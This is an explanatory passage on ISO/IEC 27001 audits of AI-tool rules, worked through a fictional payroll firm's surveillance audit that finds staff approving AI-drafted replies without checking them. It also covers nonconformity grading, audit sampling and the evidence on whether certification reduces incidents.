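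A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 3* (2016) grades a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and as minor if it doesn't. Significant doubt about whether a process is under control can justify a major grade. So can several minor nonconformities about the same issue, because together they may show a failure of the system.

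Before a certification body grants a first certificate, the client must have closed every major nonconformity and have a plan for correcting every minor one. If the body can't verify the fix for a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. A certified firm that doesn't correct its nonconformities risks suspension and eventually loses its certificate.

Auditors check an organization against its own rules as well as the standard's. ISO/IEC 17021-1 includes the client's own processes and documentation among the criteria for certification audits, and Clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC 27001 includes the organization's own requirements in internal audits. If Brackwell's policy requires agents to compare every amount with the payroll record, an auditor can test whether they do, even though ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't require that check.

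### Fifteen people out of two hundred

An auditor with a few days can't examine everything, so she samples. Suppose that ten of Brackwell's 200 employees have broken a rule and that she picks 15 employees at random. The chance that the first person she picks isn't one of the ten is 190 in 200. For the next it is 189 in 199, and so on for all 15:

190/200 × 189/199 × … × 176/186 ≈ 0.45

She has a 45% chance of picking none of the ten and a 38% chance of picking exactly one, which will look like an isolated lapse.

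Even this assumes that the auditor can recognize someone who broke the rule. Training and acknowledgement records won't show that someone used a private account at home, and that person may not admit it. If only three in ten rule-breakers would admit it, the chance that the auditor hears of no breach rises to about 80%. Finding no breaches in a sample of 15 is therefore weak evidence that staff follow the rule on private accounts.

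To have only a 5% risk of missing all ten, the auditor would have to interview 51 people, and all of them would have to be candid. The draft of ISO 19011 uses 5% as an example of an acceptable sampling risk but doesn't require it. Those interviews would take up most of a surveillance audit.

Auditors can do better with judgement-based sampling, in which they use their experience and knowledge of the risks to choose whom to ask. If an auditor sees in the risk register that payroll records pass through the support team and picks all 15 people from its 35 agents, her chance of missing all ten is about one in a thousand, provided that all ten work there. If they work in sales, she is certain to miss them. Another drawback, according to ISO's draft, is that nobody can calculate how uncertain the result is.

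Drawing a new sample each year also helps. If the ten continue for three years and an auditor picks 15 new people at random each year, the chance of missing all ten every year is about 9%. Where a system keeps a complete log, auditors don't need to sample people, because one query can count every blocked paste or every reply that an agent marked as checked.

### Whether audits reward weak rules

Suppose a competitor of Brackwell's has the rule "Staff should check AI output where appropriate", and its agents check one reply in ten. Brackwell's agents must check every reply that states an amount, and they properly check four in ten of those. Brackwell's customers get better answers, but only Brackwell has clearly broken its own rule. A manager might reasonably conclude that the way to pass an audit is to write a policy that commits the company to very little.

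The risk assessment limits how far this works. The competitor has to assess the "realistic likelihood" of wrong answers reaching customers. If its only control is optional, an auditor can ask why its risk register rates such errors as rare. That rating is hard to defend if the complaints file contains 14 corrected pay figures from the last quarter. Although the competitor would have avoided a finding about its agents, it could get one about its management, either against Clause 6.1.2, on risk assessment, or against Clause 9.1, which requires it to evaluate whether its security measures are effective.

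Each organization sets its own limit for acceptable risk. If a firm's directors openly accept frequent errors, within the law and its contracts, an auditor has little to object to. A less honest firm can choose likelihood scores that justify the rule it wants, and the evidence for such scores is often too thin for an auditor to prove them wrong. Firms therefore have an incentive to write weak rules, and it is strongest for risks that nobody measures.

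It also helps by discouraging firms from writing rules they don't intend to staff. Brackwell's agents need about 17 hours a day for their checks. If the firm won't provide those hours, it should have AI draft fewer replies and let the director decide openly on the risk. Changing "must" to "should" would only hide the shortage. A finding is also less serious than many managers fear, because a firm can keep its certificate with several minor nonconformities as long as it deals with them.

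### An audit trail at Brackwell

In October, Brackwell's certification body sends an auditor for the yearly surveillance audit. She picks two entries from the risk register and traces each one through to what staff do in practice. Risk 31 is payroll records in private accounts, and risk 32 is wrong AI-drafted answers that reach customers.

The director of customer operations signed a new treatment plan for risk 31 on 2 June, after the two pasting incidents in the spring. The auditor notes the plan's date and controls, then finds the same controls in the Statement of Applicability. The entry for data leakage prevention has changed from "No, due in March" to "Yes". The auditor asks an analyst to paste an invented payroll file into an unapproved website, and the software blocks it.

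One of the two pastings happened on 3 March, a week before Brackwell changed its data table. The auditor compares the old and new versions and finds that both ban payroll records from private accounts. The chief executive signed page one of the policy in January.

The auditor chooses the call-notes feature from the tool inventory. The entry lists a 30-day retention period for transcripts, and the head of support shows her the same figure in the tool's settings. The supplier assessment was completed before the purchase and covers training, location and subcontractors. But the vendor's notices about new subcontractors go to the head of support's personal mailbox instead of a shared one.

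The auditor selects 15 employees, eight from support and seven from other teams. The training register shows that all eight support employees attended a session in March or June. Thirteen of the 15 have acknowledged the current policy. The other two were on parental leave in January, and the system never sent them another request.

For risk 32, Brackwell relies on control B1, which requires agents to check AI-drafted explanations. Agents clicked "checked" on about 11,000 replies in September. At the auditor's request, an analyst queries how long each draft had been open before the agent clicked. In 6,380 cases, or 58%, it was five seconds or less. The auditor has a team leader compare a random 40 of these with the payroll records, and three gave the customer a wrong amount.

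She also looks at one exception and one incident. A developer had permission to try an unapproved coding tool from 6 to 20 July. The risk owner signed the form, and the last sign-in was on 17 July, so there is nothing to report. Without the form, the trial would have been a breach. The record of the March pasting is also in order. The agent reported it within 40 minutes, the security team saved the conversation before asking the vendor to delete it, and Brackwell told the customer.

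#### Management review

Clause 9.3 requires top management to review the ISMS at planned intervals. The review must consider, among other things, audit results, nonconformities, monitoring results, changes in the organization's circumstances, and the state of the risk treatment plan. It must produce decisions about improvements and any changes the ISMS needs, and the organization must keep evidence of the results.

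The auditor reads the minutes from July. A slide about AI has the line "Replies checked: 100%", and the chief executive thanked the support team. The figure was accurate, but it counted clicks, which don't show whether staff properly checked the replies. Clause 9.1 requires measurement methods that give valid results. A better slide would have included the share of clicks made within five seconds and the number of wrong amounts found in a re-checked sample.

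#### Three findings

The auditor presents her findings at a closing meeting:

| Finding | Evidence | Requirement | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some staff have not acknowledged the AI policy | 2 of 15 sampled employees | Control 5.1 | Minor nonconformity |
| Agents do not carry out control B1 as planned | 6,380 of 11,000 replies marked within five seconds, and 3 wrong amounts in 40 | Clause 8.3, under which the firm must implement its risk treatment plan | Major nonconformity |
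| One person receives the vendor's notices about subcontractors | Mailbox address in the vendor's portal | None broken | Opportunity for improvement |

The head of support objects that three wrong replies don't justify a major nonconformity. But those three came from a random sample of 40 fast clicks. If 7.5% of all 6,380 were wrong, about 480 customers received a wrong amount in one month, and allowing for chance the number could be from about 100 to 1,300. The auditor also has significant doubt that the check is under control, since most agents skip it and management believed that nobody did. If they still disagree, she records that in her report.

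Another auditor might have graded this as a minor nonconformity if all 40 replies had been correct. The definitions leave room for judgement, so a firm shouldn't give much weight to small differences between two auditors' reports.

#### Corrective action

Clause 10.2 distinguishes correcting a nonconformity from removing its cause. To correct the minor nonconformity, Brackwell asks the two parents returning from leave to read and acknowledge the policy. They were missed because the system sent its request only once, on the day of release, and only to active accounts. The clause also requires the firm to look for similar cases, and Brackwell finds five more people who were on leave at the time. The system now sends the request whenever someone's account is reactivated.

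The major nonconformity takes longer to correct because Brackwell has to re-check 6,380 replies. At two minutes each, that is 213 hours, or about six hours for each of the 35 agents. Brackwell starts with the replies that state an amount, and tells every customer who received a wrong amount.

The security manager then asks the agents why they clicked so fast. Their daily target dates from before the check existed and leaves no time for it. The team leaders lower the target, and the case system now offers the "checked" button only after the agent has opened the payroll record. Without the lower target, agents would open the record but not read it. Call notes have the same button, so she runs the same query on them.

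Brackwell must also review whether these changes worked. In January, 4% of clicks come within five seconds, and a senior agent who re-checks 100 replies finds one wrong amount. The firm keeps these results for the certification body, which has to verify the fix. The lower target costs the firm the equivalent of more than two full-time agents, which makes it a decision for top management, so the chief executive considers it at the next management review.

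### What auditors ask for

Consultants and software vendors publish checklists for control 5.10. Deiterate, which sells software for running an ISMS, reports that firms often treat acceptable use as a document that new employees sign and never see again. Other problems it lists are rules that don't mention AI tools, rules that aren't linked to the firm's classification of information, and having no process for exceptions. It advises firms to keep evidence including acceptance records, training, review history, exceptions, incidents and corrective actions. The table applies this to Brackwell's policy and lists the kinds of failure that its audit trail and rules suggest.

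| Policy clause | Evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools only | Inventory compared with sign-in records and invoices | An update adds an AI feature that nobody lists |
| Look up the information first | Data-loss alerts, and an agent's answer about a real payslip | The policy bans "sensitive" data without defining it |
| Check output against the source | Times of checks, and replies re-checked by the auditor | Staff click without comparing |
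| No unapproved agents or connections | Running agents compared with the inventory | An agent still works for someone who has left |
| Report mistakes at once | Incident register, with dates and follow-up | The register is empty, and managers take this as good news |
| Ask for an exception | Forms with a reason, a signature and an end date | Use continues after the end date |
| Approval and review | Version history and signatures | Someone changed an annex without approval |
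| Acknowledgement and training | Records compared with the current list of staff | Only recent joiners have signed |

Audit checklists describe how some practitioners work, and a firm should compare them with the standard before following them. Barker, an ISO 27001 lead auditor who sells templates, would fail a policy under control 5.10 if it lists what users should do but not what they must not do, or if it omits monitoring. He also wants to see approval within the last 12 months. Control 5.10 requires only that an organization identify, document and implement its rules. Control 5.1 requires reviews "at planned intervals", so a firm could plan them every 18 months.

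Many of his tests are sensible anyway. A list of forbidden acts helps staff and makes a rule easier to audit. But he also expects a clause telling users they should expect no privacy on company devices. A European employer that copied this would misstate the law, because the European Court of Human Rights held in *Bărbulescu* that an employer's rules can't reduce private life at work to nothing. If an auditor raises a finding based on a checklist like this, the firm can ask which requirement it has failed to meet, since every nonconformity has to cite one.

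### How much auditors know about AI

An auditor with little experience of AI could confirm that a chatbot is on Brackwell's approved list without realizing that a private account with the same vendor has different terms. She might also accept "training off" without asking about retention or feedback buttons.

The accreditation rules don't guarantee that an auditor has this knowledge. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, the standard of that name replaced varied industry qualifications with a common framework based on competence. In 2024, ISO/IEC 27006-1 dropped its requirements for fixed amounts of training and experience, such as four years of full-time work. A certification body can therefore send a less experienced auditor who builds AI agents or a veteran who has never used one. IAF's transition rules don't mention AI, but the draft of ISO 19011 lists the ability to audit emerging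 technology among the considerations for deciding what competence an audit needs.

A certification body can add a technical expert to an audit team. IAS explains that the expert may not act as an auditor and must work alongside one. The expert's hours don't count toward the required length of the audit, so the certification body must pay for the extra hours or charge the client for them. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, but an auditor who works only on ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't have to meet them.

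Brackwell has the right to ask about the auditors' background. If nobody on the audit team has audited AI tools before, Brackwell might request an expert for half a day, though few companies do because it makes the audit harder. It can get much of the same benefit by choosing an internal auditor who knows how the tools work, or by having a consultant with that knowledge assist the internal auditor.

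### What a certificate shows

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that an independent body examined a sample of a management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard's requirements. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen note in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* that the scope may be as narrow as one local office or as broad as an entire corporation. Brackwell's scope doesn't include the AI tool that scores job applicants.

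An ISO 27001 certificate doesn't prove legal compliance. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to consider whether the system can ensure that the client meets its legal obligations, but notes that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The audit report must also carry a disclaimer that the work relied on sampling, but customers usually see only the certificate.

There is little evidence on whether certified firms have fewer security incidents. Özmen and colleagues found only a few empirical studies of certification's effects, most of which measured share-price reactions. A study of 32 American companies found no significant share-price reaction when they announced certification, and another of 25 firms in Europe and the United States found no benefit. However, a study of 111 announcements found a positive reaction, and one of 143 American listed firms found higher profitability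 and labour productivity. *An Empirical Investigation of the Economic Value of Information Security Management System* (Shoraka, 2011) found that markets reacted no differently to breaches at certified and uncertified firms. Share prices reflect what investors believe, and investors know little about a firm's daily practices, such as how carefully a support team handles payslips.

Surveys are more direct but have a different weakness. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, cites a survey by the certification body BSI in which 45% of 645 certified organizations reported fewer security incidents within the first year. The figure has no comparison group. Incident numbers vary from year to year, so many uncertified firms would also have had fewer incidents than the year before. Firms that sought certification after an unusually bad year would probably have improved without it.

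Pandey's thesis analyses 40 major data breaches at certified and uncertified organizations, and identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas most relevant to prevention. This analysis can suggest which controls matter, but showing whether certification lowers the risk would also require knowing how many similar certified and uncertified firms had no breach.

The best evidence is about security controls rather than certification. In raw data, firms that invest more in security often have more incidents, because many invest only after an attack. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* adjusted for this in a survey of Israeli firms by using their answers about a government cybersecurity directive, which could influence their precautions independently of past attacks. After this adjustment, firms that adopted more controls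 were less likely to suffer a breach. This supports ISO/IEC 27001's requirement that firms choose and implement controls. The study doesn't show that audits add any benefit, and it doesn't examine AI rules separately.

Amtivo, which sells certification, states that ISO/IEC 27001 "cannot prevent cyber breaches" but can improve prevention and speed up the response. It estimates that a first certificate for a small single-site organization costs roughly £3,675 to £4,425, which pays for only a few days of an auditor's time.

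A hospital that wants to buy Brackwell's payroll software but worries about AI should therefore ask for more than the certificate. It could check the scope statement to see whether the support team is included, and the Statement of Applicability for the controls on AI tools. It could also ask which AI vendors receive its staff's records, what share of AI-drafted replies an agent checks, and what the last audit found. Brackwell may be reluctant to describe the major nonconformity from October, but it can show the hospital the log query, the lower target and the January results, which give much more information about its replies than the certificate does.
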